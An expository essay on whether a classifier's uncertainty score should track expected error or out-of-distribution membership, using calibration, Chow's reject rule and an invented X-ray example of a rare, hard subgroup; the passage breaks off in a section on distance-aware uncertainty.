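# Should predictive uncertainty track error or membership in the training distribution? The case of rare, hard groups within the training domain

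## What can an uncertainty score report?

Predictive uncertainty is a number attached to a single prediction from a machine-learning model that indicates how much a user should trust the prediction. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model might use the number to decide whether to accept the diagnosis or look at the scan again. The number could measure expected error, which is roughly how likely the prediction is to be wrong, or distribution membership, which is whether the input comes from the distribution that produced the training data. The two often go together, since models tend to do well on the kinds of cases that were common in their training data and badly on kinds that were missing from it. But they can differ for a rare hard group, a small subpopulation that belongs to the training distribution but on which the model errs far more than average. There is no obvious reason that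 a check for inputs from outside the training distribution would flag such a group.

### From an input to a confidence

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one class on a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a number for each class, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the logit for class k. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network picks the first class, and its confidence is the probability it gives that class, 0.67.

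*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a small study of when an image classifier should decline to answer, describes two common uncertainty scores computed from these probabilities. The first is one minus the confidence, which is 0.33 here. The second is the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when a single class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. In the example, the entropy is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

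Softmax always divides all the probability among the listed classes, leaving nothing for "none of these".

### Error, and a model's own estimate of it

A loss is a penalty for a prediction, given the true answer. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard definition of a model's error on a distribution, which is its average loss over inputs and labels from that distribution. For a single prediction, the relevant quantity is the average loss that this fixed model would incur on inputs like this one. With this 0-or-1 loss, that average is the probability of being wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the probability of being right as η(x) = Pr(h(x) = Y | X = x), the chance that classifier h gives the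 correct label Y when the input is x.

Nobody directly observes the probability that a prediction is wrong. Each prediction turns out either right or wrong, so estimating an error rate requires many similar cases. Someone has to decide which cases count as similar, and much of the difficulty with rare groups starts with that decision.

An uncertainty score can report the model's own estimate of its loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines predictive uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action if the model's probabilities were true. The measure depends on the choice of loss, so squared error gives the variance and logarithmic loss gives the entropy. But this expectation uses the model's beliefs, which may not match the world. The paper concludes that uncertainty and actual performance are separate quantities, and that only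 a comparison with outside ground truth can show whether uncertainty is a good guide to performance.

Calibration is one such comparison. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so no one can check it on a single case. The textbook also gives the degenerate example of a classifier that assigns every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about which predictions are wrong.

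Calibration differs from ranking, which is the ability to assign higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to right ones. A model's confidences might range from 0.90 to 0.99 when it is right only 80% of the time. Lowering them all can bring their average to 80% without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot find that such rescaling therefore does little to improve ranking.

### Noise and ignorance

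Researchers often divide uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model or its data, and more data could reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a table measured many times, where each measurement is still slightly off because the error comes from reading the ruler. The textbook's example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats and would improve with more pictures of them.

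The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce noise that had looked irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. The outcome is normally a matter of chance, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance, so the uncertainty would then count as epistemic.

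A popular way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses an ensemble, meaning several models trained separately on the same task. This method treats the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty, the average of the members' own entropies as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. Suppose two members each give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog". Their predictions are identical, so the epistemic part is zero. If one member instead gives 100% to "cat" and the other gives 100% to "dog", the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement and is epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues regard this split as an estimate, sometimes a very inaccurate one, of what further data would resolve.

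They also complain that the literature uses "epistemic uncertainty" for several different quantities, some based on variance, some on information and some on the density of the training data. The density version matters most here because it treats "the model lacks knowledge" and "inputs like this are rare" as the same thing by definition, when experiments should determine whether they coincide. A rare group may be hard because the model has seen too few examples of it, or because its members are ambiguous even to experts, and a count of similar training cases cannot distinguish these two causes.

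### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

The word "unfamiliar" is similarly ambiguous. In one sense, it describes where an input came from. An in-domain input comes from the training distribution, however rare its kind, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution, such as a new class or a new type of camera. It may be impossible to tell from an individual input which distribution it came from. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a simple example in which the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source has the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, such as 0.1. Points from the second source are OOD by origin, but they lie close to the peak of the training curve. Their average log density under that curve is about −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training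 data, so a rule that flags low density would flag training points more often than OOD points. Zhang and Wischik also discuss an earlier experiment with a similar result for images, in which a density model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it was trained on.

An input can also be unfamiliar because similar inputs are rare, even though it comes from the right source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that an outlier may lie in a low-density region of the training distribution without any shift in that distribution. Rare hard groups are usually unfamiliar in this sense. Density scores are designed to measure how rarely similar inputs occur in the training data. They usually work on a network's internal features, the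 numbers in the layer just before the logits. One common version fits a bell-shaped cluster to the features of each class and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest cluster.

Usage of the term OOD varies. Valdenegro-Toro's textbook describes dog breeds missing from a training set as holes in it, and counts pictures of those breeds as OOD. If the classification depends instead on where a picture comes from, a breed that appears once in a hundred thousand pictures is in-domain even when a particular training set contains none.

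The remaining and most extreme sense is being outside the support of the training distribution. The support is roughly the region where data can occur. Every neighbourhood of a point in it, however small, has some probability of producing an input. Chen and Xia show that the training distribution does not determine the label probabilities outside the support, so any values there would be consistent with it. More data from the same source would eventually show how often each label occurs in a sparse region inside the support, but no amount would do so outside it, where a model's output rests on extrapolation. An input from outside the support is certainly OOD, but an OOD input can also lie inside the support, as the narrow bell curve shows.

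### New classes and changed appearances

OOD inputs can come from a semantic shift or a covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Both of the classifier's possible answers are wrong, but it may still be confident if the airplane shares features that separate cats from dogs. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the relation between input and label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian stays the same, and the model may or may not predict it.

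Much work on OOD detection aims to detect only new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), one such detector, treats inputs with a changed appearance as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, think this is too narrow, because changes that preserve the label also cause failures in most applications. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of OOD data and warn that researchers may mistake progress on one kind for general progress. A claim that a score "detects OOD inputs" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind of OOD input.

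### What the scores are for

Failure detection means ranking predictions so that wrong ones receive higher uncertainty than right ones. Jaeger and colleagues define its target as a failure label, which is 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means ranking inputs so that OOD ones receive higher scores than in-domain ones. Its target is an outlier label, which does not depend on the classifier's prediction, so retraining the classifier can change the failure labels but not the outlier labels.

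Selective prediction puts a score to use by letting the model abstain when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which the user sets according to the costs of errors and abstentions. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers. The average loss on those inputs is the selective risk, a quantity that *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses as a test of uncertainty estimates in general. In one of Gogulapati's tests the classifier got 708 of 10,000 images wrong, an error rate of 7.08%. With a threshold on entropy it answered 84.82% of the images and erred on 2.05% of those. (For models that predict a range of values, "interval coverage" has a different meaning, the share of true values that fall inside the range.)

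A ranking is usually summarized by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. What counts as positive depends on the task. For Gogulapati's classifier, one minus the confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 with errors as the positive cases. Valdenegro-Toro reports an AUROC of 0.97 for entropy with OOD inputs as the positive cases, using a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Even there, some malformed digits had high entropy and some of the clothing had low entropy. An AUROC for detecting errors can't substitute for one for detecting OOD inputs, or vice versa.

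### An invented example

In a made-up example, a classifier reads 10,000 X-rays, all from the same hospitals and machines that supplied its training data. Of these, 9,600 are of common kinds, and the classifier errs on 4% of them (384 errors). The other 400 show a rare form of disease, and it errs on 40% of those (160 errors). It assigns 95% confidence to every prediction.

Overall, the model is right 94.56% of the time, within half a percentage point of its confidence, so it looks calibrated. This is almost the textbook's degenerate case. Yet the rare scans make up 4% of the total and account for 29% of the errors. For a patient in that group, the model reports 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Only a check within groups would expose this gap.

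The confidence is the same for every scan, so it cannot rank them, and its AUROC for failure detection is 0.5. A score equal to each group's true error rate, 0.04 or 0.40, would raise this to about 0.63. The AUROC would be no higher because most errors are among the common scans, where this score cannot separate them from correct classifications. A perfect test of distribution membership would also have an AUROC of 0.5, since every scan is in-domain. A density score might flag the rare scans if the network's features reflect what makes them rare, but it would flag them even if the classifier classified them all correctly.

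The table below sorts inputs by origin and by error, with "familiar" meaning in-domain. Its example of an unfamiliar but easy input is adapted from Jaeger and colleagues, who describe a classifier for apes and bears that is tested on apes of a breed absent from training. The rare scans belong in the top right cell.

| | Low error | High error |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar (in-domain)** | The common X-rays, with 4% errors | The rare X-rays, with 40% errors |
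| **Unfamiliar (OOD)** | Apes of a new breed that the classifier still labels "ape" | An airplane shown to a classifier for cats and dogs |

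## Why should uncertainty correspond to expected error?

The usual argument for tying uncertainty to expected error starts from how people use the score. A doctor shouldn't accept a model's diagnosis if it is likely enough to be wrong. How unusual the scan is matters only so far as it affects that likelihood or the cost of a second reading.

### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a classifier that may abstain. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. Let r(x) be the expected error on input x, which is 1 − η(x) in the notation introduced earlier. The expected loss from answering is then r(x). The total loss is a sum over inputs, and a decision about one input does not change the loss on any other, so the best policy picks the option with the lower expected loss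 for each input. The model should therefore abstain when r(x) > c and answer when r(x) < c, and either choice is optimal when they are equal. If a wrong answer has a loss of L instead of 1, the threshold becomes c/L.

This rule does not depend on how often inputs like x occur. A rare kind of input adds little to the total loss, but its rarity reduces the loss from answering and the loss from abstaining by the same factor, so frequency cancels when the two are compared.

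In the X-ray example, suppose that passing a scan to a doctor is a tenth as bad as an error, so c = 0.1. The expected error is 0.04 on the common scans and 0.40 on the rare ones, so the classifier should answer on the common scans and defer the rare ones. For comparison, the table below includes a policy of deferring 400 other scans that look odd for a harmless reason, such as a necklace left on. The classifier errs on only 4% of these scans.

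| Policy | Errors | Deferred scans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 544 | 0 | 544 |
| Defer the 400 rare scans | 384 | 400 | 384 + 40 = 424 |
| Defer 400 unusual but easy scans | 528 | 400 | 528 + 40 = 568 |

Deferring either the rare scans or the odd-looking ones incurs a penalty equivalent to 40 errors. Deferring the rare scans prevents 160 errors, but deferring the odd-looking ones prevents only 16, so deferring the odd-looking ones is worse than never abstaining.

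The best policy depends on c. At c = 0.5, where a referral is half as bad as an error, the classifier should answer every scan, because even the rare scans have an expected error below 0.5. At c = 0.03, it should refer every scan, for a total loss of 300.

If a clinic has time to reread only 400 scans, it should reread the 400 with the highest expected loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove a version of this that covers every possible number of answered inputs. They plot a model's average loss on the inputs it answers against how many it answers, and show that answering inputs in order of increasing expected loss minimizes the expected area under the curve. For example, take three inputs with expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Answering them in that order gives running averages of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.18. The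 reverse order gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.43. Only the order of the uncertainty scores matters here, whereas Chow's rule also needs each score to fall on the correct side of the threshold c.

Both results assume that the expected errors are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The invented classifier is an extreme case of inaccurate estimation. Its 95% confidence on every scan implies an expected error of 0.05, which is below c, so it would never abstain and would incur the full cost of 544. The decision argument therefore supports a score that follows the actual error rate, and supports using a model's own estimate of its error only where that estimate is accurate.

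The X-ray example contains no OOD inputs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, add such inputs to Chow's set-up and assign separate losses to answering and rejecting them. The best score is then the expected error plus a multiple of p_O(x)/p_I(x), the ratio of x's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the training distribution. The extra term comes from the same comparison of losses, since answering an OOD input also does harm. Without OOD inputs, the term vanishes and the best rule depends only on expected error.

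### Expected loss and excess risk

Chow's rule makes no distinction between errors that come from noise and errors that come from ignorance. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP* (short for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction"), offer definitions that separate them. For a predictor f and a loss function l, the expected loss at x is

R(f, x) = E[l(Y, f(x)) | X = x].

This can serve as the total uncertainty. The Bayes predictor f* is the one that gives, for every x, the output with the lowest expected loss under the true label probabilities. More data could not improve on it, so its expected loss, A(x) = R(f*, x), measures aleatoric uncertainty. What remains is the excess risk,

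ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x),

which Lahlou and colleagues take as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Expected squared loss is the sum of noise and excess risk. Suppose a patient's blood pressure readings vary around a mean of 120 with a standard deviation of 5, and a model predicts 132. The expected squared loss is 5² + 12² = 169, of which 25 is noise and 144 is excess risk.

Suppose the classifier errs on 40% of the rare X-rays. The best possible reader might err on 35% of them because the disease is barely visible, which makes the excess risk 5 percentage points, or on only 2%, which makes it 38 points. Under Chow's rule with a fixed c, the classifier defers in both cases, which makes sense if deferral means a further test that settles the diagnosis. But if deferral means a second look at the same image by a doctor who performs as well as anyone could, the doctor will still err at the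 rate A(x). The expected loss from deferring is then A(x) plus some amount t for the doctor's time, so deferring is worthwhile when R(f, x) > A(x) + t, that is, when the excess risk exceeds t. With t = 0.1, the hospital should refer the scans if the best reader would err on 2% of them, but not if that reader would err on 35%. So even for abstention, the right quantity depends on what happens after the model abstains.

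Lahlou and colleagues prefer excess risk to ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty because disagreement captures only part of the excess risk. It can capture the part that comes from having a finite training set, since separately trained models may then give different answers. It can miss the part that arises when no model of the chosen kind, trained in the chosen way, gets close to the Bayes predictor, because all the members of an ensemble may then make the same mistake. If every member reads a rare tumour as scar tissue, the ensemble shows no disagreement, although its excess risk is large.

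### Training one model to predict another's loss

A loss predictor is a model that estimates another model's loss. In the simplest form of DEUP, a developer trains the main model, runs it on labelled examples held out from training, and records the loss on each one. The developer then fits the loss predictor to these losses by minimizing squared error. Predicting the average minimizes squared error, so the loss predictor can learn the error rate among similar examples even if every recorded loss is 0 or 1. The developer has to use held-out examples because the main model has already fitted its training data, so its losses there are too low.

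Subtracting an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Repeated measurements of the same input can provide that estimate. When no estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise to zero and accept that this will overstate epistemic uncertainty.

Predicting the main model's loss is harder if that model keeps learning, since its loss at x usually falls once x joins the training set. The second model then needs information about the training data as well as about x. Lahlou and colleagues tried combinations of four inputs: x itself, a marker for whether x is in the training set, an estimate of the training density at x, and the variance of the predictions across several models. They found that x alone was not enough. Density can help predict error, and the second model learns from the recorded losses how much weight to give it. If unusual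 scans turn out to be easy, the second model can learn to ignore their rarity.

In one test, Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. DEUP and an ensemble were equally good at OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.933 each. But DEUP was better at ranking the house-number photographs by the main model's loss, with a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.38 (where 1 would be a perfect match). The gap is modest, but it shows that two methods can detect OOD inputs equally well and still differ in how well they predict loss. The experiment did not isolate a rare hard group, though Lahlou and colleagues suggest in a footnote that "rare but challenging inputs" could be sent to a human.

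Such groups are difficult for loss predictors because they supply few held-out examples. Among 1,000 held-out X-rays, about 40 would be rare scans, and the classifier would get about 16 of those wrong. That is enough for the second model to estimate that the group's error rate is well above 10%, provided that its inputs distinguish the group from other scans. If they do not, the second model will predict an error rate of about 5.4% for every scan, and the classifier will never abstain.

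### Which inputs, which loss, whose labels?

The phrase "inputs like this one" in the definition of expected error leaves open which inputs count as alike. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, classify loss predictors by the information they receive. The most limited kind receives only the main model's prediction. A stronger kind also receives the input, and a stronger one still receives further features of it, which may come from inside the main model or from elsewhere. As an example of information from elsewhere, they describe a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained by someone else and adds its own doctors' observations and patients' histories. (They also prove that a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate only where the model is miscalibrated on some identifiable group.)

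The invented classifier has the same confidence everywhere, so a loss predictor with access only to its predictions could do no better than estimate 5.44% for every scan. With features that reveal the rare disease, it could estimate 4% for the common scans and 40% for the rare ones. Further information might show that 1,000 of the common scans are blurred and account for 300 of the 384 errors on common scans. The expected error would then be 30% on the blurred scans and about 1% on the other 8,600. Each of these figures is a correct average over a different set of scans, but they are not equally useful. With c = 0.1, the best policies based on the three sets of estimates have total losses of 544, 424 and 224.

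Dividing cases into finer groups never makes decisions worse on average if the error rates are accurate, but finer groups contain fewer examples from which to estimate those rates. In the master's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) simulated how many samples a test of calibration within a subgroup would need. With a 10% tolerance, the test needed about 10,000 samples to keep the chance of failing a perfectly calibrated model below 1%. Estimating a single error rate takes far fewer samples, but there are only 400 of the rare X-rays in all.

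Expected error also depends on the loss, and changing the loss can change which of two inputs is more uncertain. Suppose a model correctly reports class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for input A and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for input B. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the expected loss is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A is more uncertain. Under logarithmic loss, the expected loss is the entropy, which is 0.69 for A and 0.95 for B, so B is more uncertain. Hofman and colleagues tested the effect of the loss with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on forest-cover data. Abstention worked best when the uncertainty score used the same loss as the evaluation, and the benefit was largest for 0-or-1 loss.

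In medicine, the choice of loss can determine whether a model should answer or defer to a doctor. Suppose a model classifies a scan as healthy when there is an 8% chance of disease, and deferring has a loss of c = 0.1. If all errors have a loss of 1, the expected loss of answering is 0.08, so the model should answer. If a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 0.8, so the model should defer. The uncertainty score should reflect this difference, because otherwise the wrong scans would go to the doctor. No single score can therefore suit every user of a model, since users may weigh the same errors differently.

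A harder problem is deciding what counts as an error when people disagree about the right answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a language task with three possible labels and 100 human votes on each example. It considered an ideal classifier that reports the exact share of votes for each label. This classifier's top answer always matches the majority, so by the usual standard it is 100% accurate. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so the average gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.25. By this measure, it is worse calibrated than RoBERTa, a language model that was right 74% of the time and had a gap of only 0.14.

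The choice of label affects decisions as well as measurements. If 60 of 100 radiologists would call a scan healthy, the answer "healthy" has an expected error of 0 against the majority view and 0.4 against the view of a radiologist picked at random. With c = 0.1, the model should answer under the majority standard but abstain under the random-radiologist standard. A later biopsy would provide a third standard, and might show that the majority was wrong. Chow's argument applies to any of these standards and doesn't determine which one to use. Experts may well disagree about rare diseases, so someone has to choose a standard before "expected error" has a definite meaning for those cases.

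### Defining "out-of-distribution" by what a model can handle

If expected error is what matters, one response is to redefine OOD so that it refers to error too. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the standard definition, in which OOD inputs come from a different source distribution, but also offers an alternative that covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Part of the motivation for redefining OOD is that a monitor based on the standard definition rejects valid inputs and misses in-domain errors, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out.

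Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make out-of-distribution detection depend on the deployed model. An input should be accepted if the model classifies it correctly and rejected if it does not, wherever the input came from. This means rejecting all images of new classes and any in-domain images the model misclassifies, but accepting a sketch or painting that it classifies correctly.

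Results on artistic and other renditions of familiar objects show why a blanket policy of accepting or rejecting all images with changed appearances works badly. A standard network trained on photographs classified 36.2% of the renditions correctly, while a network based on CLIP, a model trained on a much more varied collection of images, managed 60.6%. Accepting all the renditions would mean errors on nearly two thirds of them with the standard network, and rejecting them all would discard predictions that are mostly correct with the CLIP network. The right treatment of a given picture can therefore depend on the model, even though the picture's origin stays the same.

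Valentin's thesis starts from a similar complaint but reaches a different definition. Its example is a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. If the training distribution contained no eagles, a picture with an eagle in the corner is strictly out-of-distribution, but the eagle should not affect the estimate. Valentin therefore calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications, and proposes counting an input as in-distribution if it has a true label, if retrained versions of the model make similar predictions on it, and if their uncertainty estimates are very likely to be well calibrated there.

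Averly and Chao's definition would accept the 240 rare X-rays that the classifier gets right and reject the 160 that it gets wrong, whereas Valentin's would exclude the whole group, because the classifier is 95% confident but only 60% accurate on it. If the classifier's confidence fell to 60% and retrained versions agreed with it, Valentin's definition would count the group as in-distribution despite the classifier's many errors. Valentin's definition therefore depends on whether a user can rely on the uncertainty estimate, rather than on whether each prediction is right. Valentin acknowledges that agreement between retrained models is weak evidence, since models with a similar structure may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

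Both proposals accept most of the decision argument, but they probably don't need the word "distribution". Nobody can sort the 160 misclassified scans from the other 240 before learning the diagnoses, so a score can at best estimate the probability that each scan is misclassified, which is its expected error. In effect, Averly and Chao propose failure detection on a wider range of inputs. Calling this OOD detection makes it harder to ask whether the inputs have started to come from somewhere new, which a hospital might want to know even while its error rate is still low.

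### Uses that call for a different score

Uncertainty is also used in active learning, where a developer chooses which unlabelled examples to have people label, so that the model improves as much as possible for the effort. Total expected error is a poor guide to that choice. Suppose that a classifier errs on 45% of badly blurred scans, where the best possible reader would err on 43%, and on 15% of scans of an uncommon fracture, where the best possible reader would err on 2%. With c = 0.1, the classifier should abstain on both kinds. But labelling more blurred scans could reduce the error on them by at most 2 percentage points, while labelling more fracture scans could reduce it by up to 13.

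Even excess risk may mislead the developer, because it includes errors that the model would keep making no matter how many labels it received. Lahlou and colleagues reply that what a neural network can represent in practice depends partly on its training data, so more examples from a region can remove such errors too. That seems plausible for many networks, but it depends on how they learn and does not follow from the definition of excess risk.

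Hofman and colleagues argue that no single measure of uncertainty is best for every task, and compare several measures on three tasks. For selective prediction, their theorem supports using total uncertainty under the loss that the user cares about. In their active learning experiments, the best measure was epistemic uncertainty under 0-or-1 loss, which is zero whenever all members of an ensemble give the same class the highest probability. If one member gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 60%, the difference doesn't affect this measure. The rationale is that a label is most useful where the members disagree about which class is correct.

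The same measure did worst at OOD detection. With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, its AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.872 for epistemic uncertainty under logarithmic loss, which also responds to differences in confidence. Hofman and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the logarithmic version is better in general, because OOD detection results depend on the choice of OOD inputs. They also question the common practice of judging measures of epistemic uncertainty by how well they guide abstention, because total uncertainty is the right criterion for that task.

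A deployed system may have to do several of these jobs at once. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, treats flagging OOD inputs and abstaining from untrustworthy predictions as separate tasks, although a system can do either by thresholding a score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) objects that researchers mostly evaluate the two tasks separately, even though a real classifier will receive both in-domain and OOD inputs, and calls for evaluating the system as a whole. Such an evaluation still requires weighting each kind of mistake, for example by deciding how many missed OOD inputs are as bad as one wrong diagnosis of a rare disease.

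## What is the case for tracking membership in the training distribution?

The argument from decisions assumes that someone can estimate the expected error on a given input. Proponents of tracking membership doubt that this is possible for inputs unlike the training data. A loss predictor like the one Lahlou and colleagues propose learns from held-out examples, which usually come from the training distribution too, so its estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate on other inputs. On this view, a user needs to know whether an input is in-domain before relying on any estimate of error.

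### Where error estimates lose their support

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes this doubt precise. Suppose someone wants to estimate a classifier's accuracy on inputs from a new source, using labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. Without restrictions on the classifier, they can work out its accuracy only if the training distribution, the new inputs and their assumptions about the shift together determine the label probabilities for the new inputs. No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift.

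For example, a hospital might start to see scans with a pattern that was absent from training, and its classifier might label all of them healthy. The pattern could be a harmless trace of a new scanner or the sign of a new disease. The training data and the new scans would look the same either way, so any method that estimates the error rate from these alone must give the same answer in both cases, even though the true rate on these scans is near 0 if the pattern is harmless and near 1 if it is a sign of disease.

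A membership score would not separate the two cases either. It gives the hospital a reason to distrust the error estimate, but whether to abstain still depends on how likely each explanation is. The impossibility result also matters little for rare, hard groups, where the only obstacle is a shortage of labelled examples.

Inputs from unseen classes raise a different problem, because the classifier has no correct label to choose. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 to find abnormal ones, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19. If a classifier must instead name a disease from a list without COVID-19, its expected error on COVID-19 scans is 1. An uncertainty estimate that tracks error could in principle report this, but softmax probabilities cannot, because they sum to 1 over the listed classes.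 Evidence that an input falls outside the training distribution is then useful for predicting error, so tracking membership helps to track error.

Membership is practical to track because checking it takes no labels. A hospital needs diagnoses to confirm an error rate, and those might arrive months after the scans, but it can compare new scans with old ones immediately. An operator who learns that the inputs have changed can investigate before the error rate is known. Goldwasser and colleagues add that noticing a group of unusual COVID-19 scans could be valuable even in hindsight.

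Such a check will also flag harmless changes, and it can miss harmful ones if it tests inputs one at a time. In the invented X-ray example, suppose the share of rare scans rises from 4% to 20%. Each scan is still of a kind found in the training distribution, but the overall error rate rises from 5.4% to 11.2%. Comparing batches of scans could reveal the change, but not which diagnoses were wrong.

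### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

The idea that a classifier may have two separate reasons to abstain is decades old. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson with first proposing distance rejection, in 1993, which rejects outliers by putting a threshold on the density of the inputs. Dubuisson and Masson contrasted it with ambiguity rejection, in which a classifier following Chow's rule declines to choose among classes that fit the input about equally well. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, keep the distinction but call the rejection of unfamiliar inputs "novelty rejection".

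Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) state both rules in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They use Chow's rule for ambiguity, where the expected error is one minus the highest class probability and C_r is the cost of rejection.

An input x is distant if

f(x) < C_D, with f(x) = Σⱼ P(j) f(x | j),

where f(x) is the density of inputs from all the known classes combined and C_D is a threshold.

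An example with two equally common classes shows how the rules differ. Their inputs follow bell curves with means of 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Here C_r is 0.3 and C_D is 0.02, the values Boatas and colleagues use in their example.

| Input x | Density f(x) | Highest class probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.50 | Reject as ambiguous |
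| 10 | 0.000000003 | Above 0.9999 | Reject as distant |

The input at 10 is far from both classes but much closer to the one centred on 4, which therefore gets nearly all the probability. Le Capitaine and Frélicot point out that class probabilities must sum to one, and that scores without this constraint often make it easier to distinguish an input that fits several classes from one that fits none.

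A rare hard group can pass both tests. If a group makes up 1% of inputs but has a standard deviation of only 0.1, its peak density is about 0.04, above the threshold. A classifier that is confidently wrong about this group would not reject its members as distant or ambiguous.

Boatas and colleagues applied the rules to catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. They had measurements from a fresh converter and one worn to the legal emission limit, but ageing more converters on test benches would have been too expensive. Distance rejection can flag a converter as unlike either example, but it does not distinguish one that is partly worn and still legal from one worn beyond the limit. Boatas and colleagues therefore used their knowledge of ageing to mark out one region where an unfamiliar converter was probably good and another where it was probably worse than the limit. This considerably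 supports the case for tracking expected error, because the system needed to estimate whether the converter had failed as well as whether it was familiar.

### Distance awareness and its minimax argument

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for tracking how far an input is from the training data. Its example is a chatbot that is meant for weather questions, but whose users may type anything.

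They judge predictions with a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss with its lowest expected value only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One such rule is the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Ideally, a model would minimize this loss over all possible inputs, but the training data do not constrain the labels outside the domain. Liu and colleagues therefore minimize the worst case over every way the labels there could turn out. With K classes, the solution is

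p(y | x) = p(y | x, in domain) × P(in domain) + (1/K) × P(outside domain).

So an in-domain input gets the model's usual prediction, and an input from outside gets a uniform one, with equal probability for every class.

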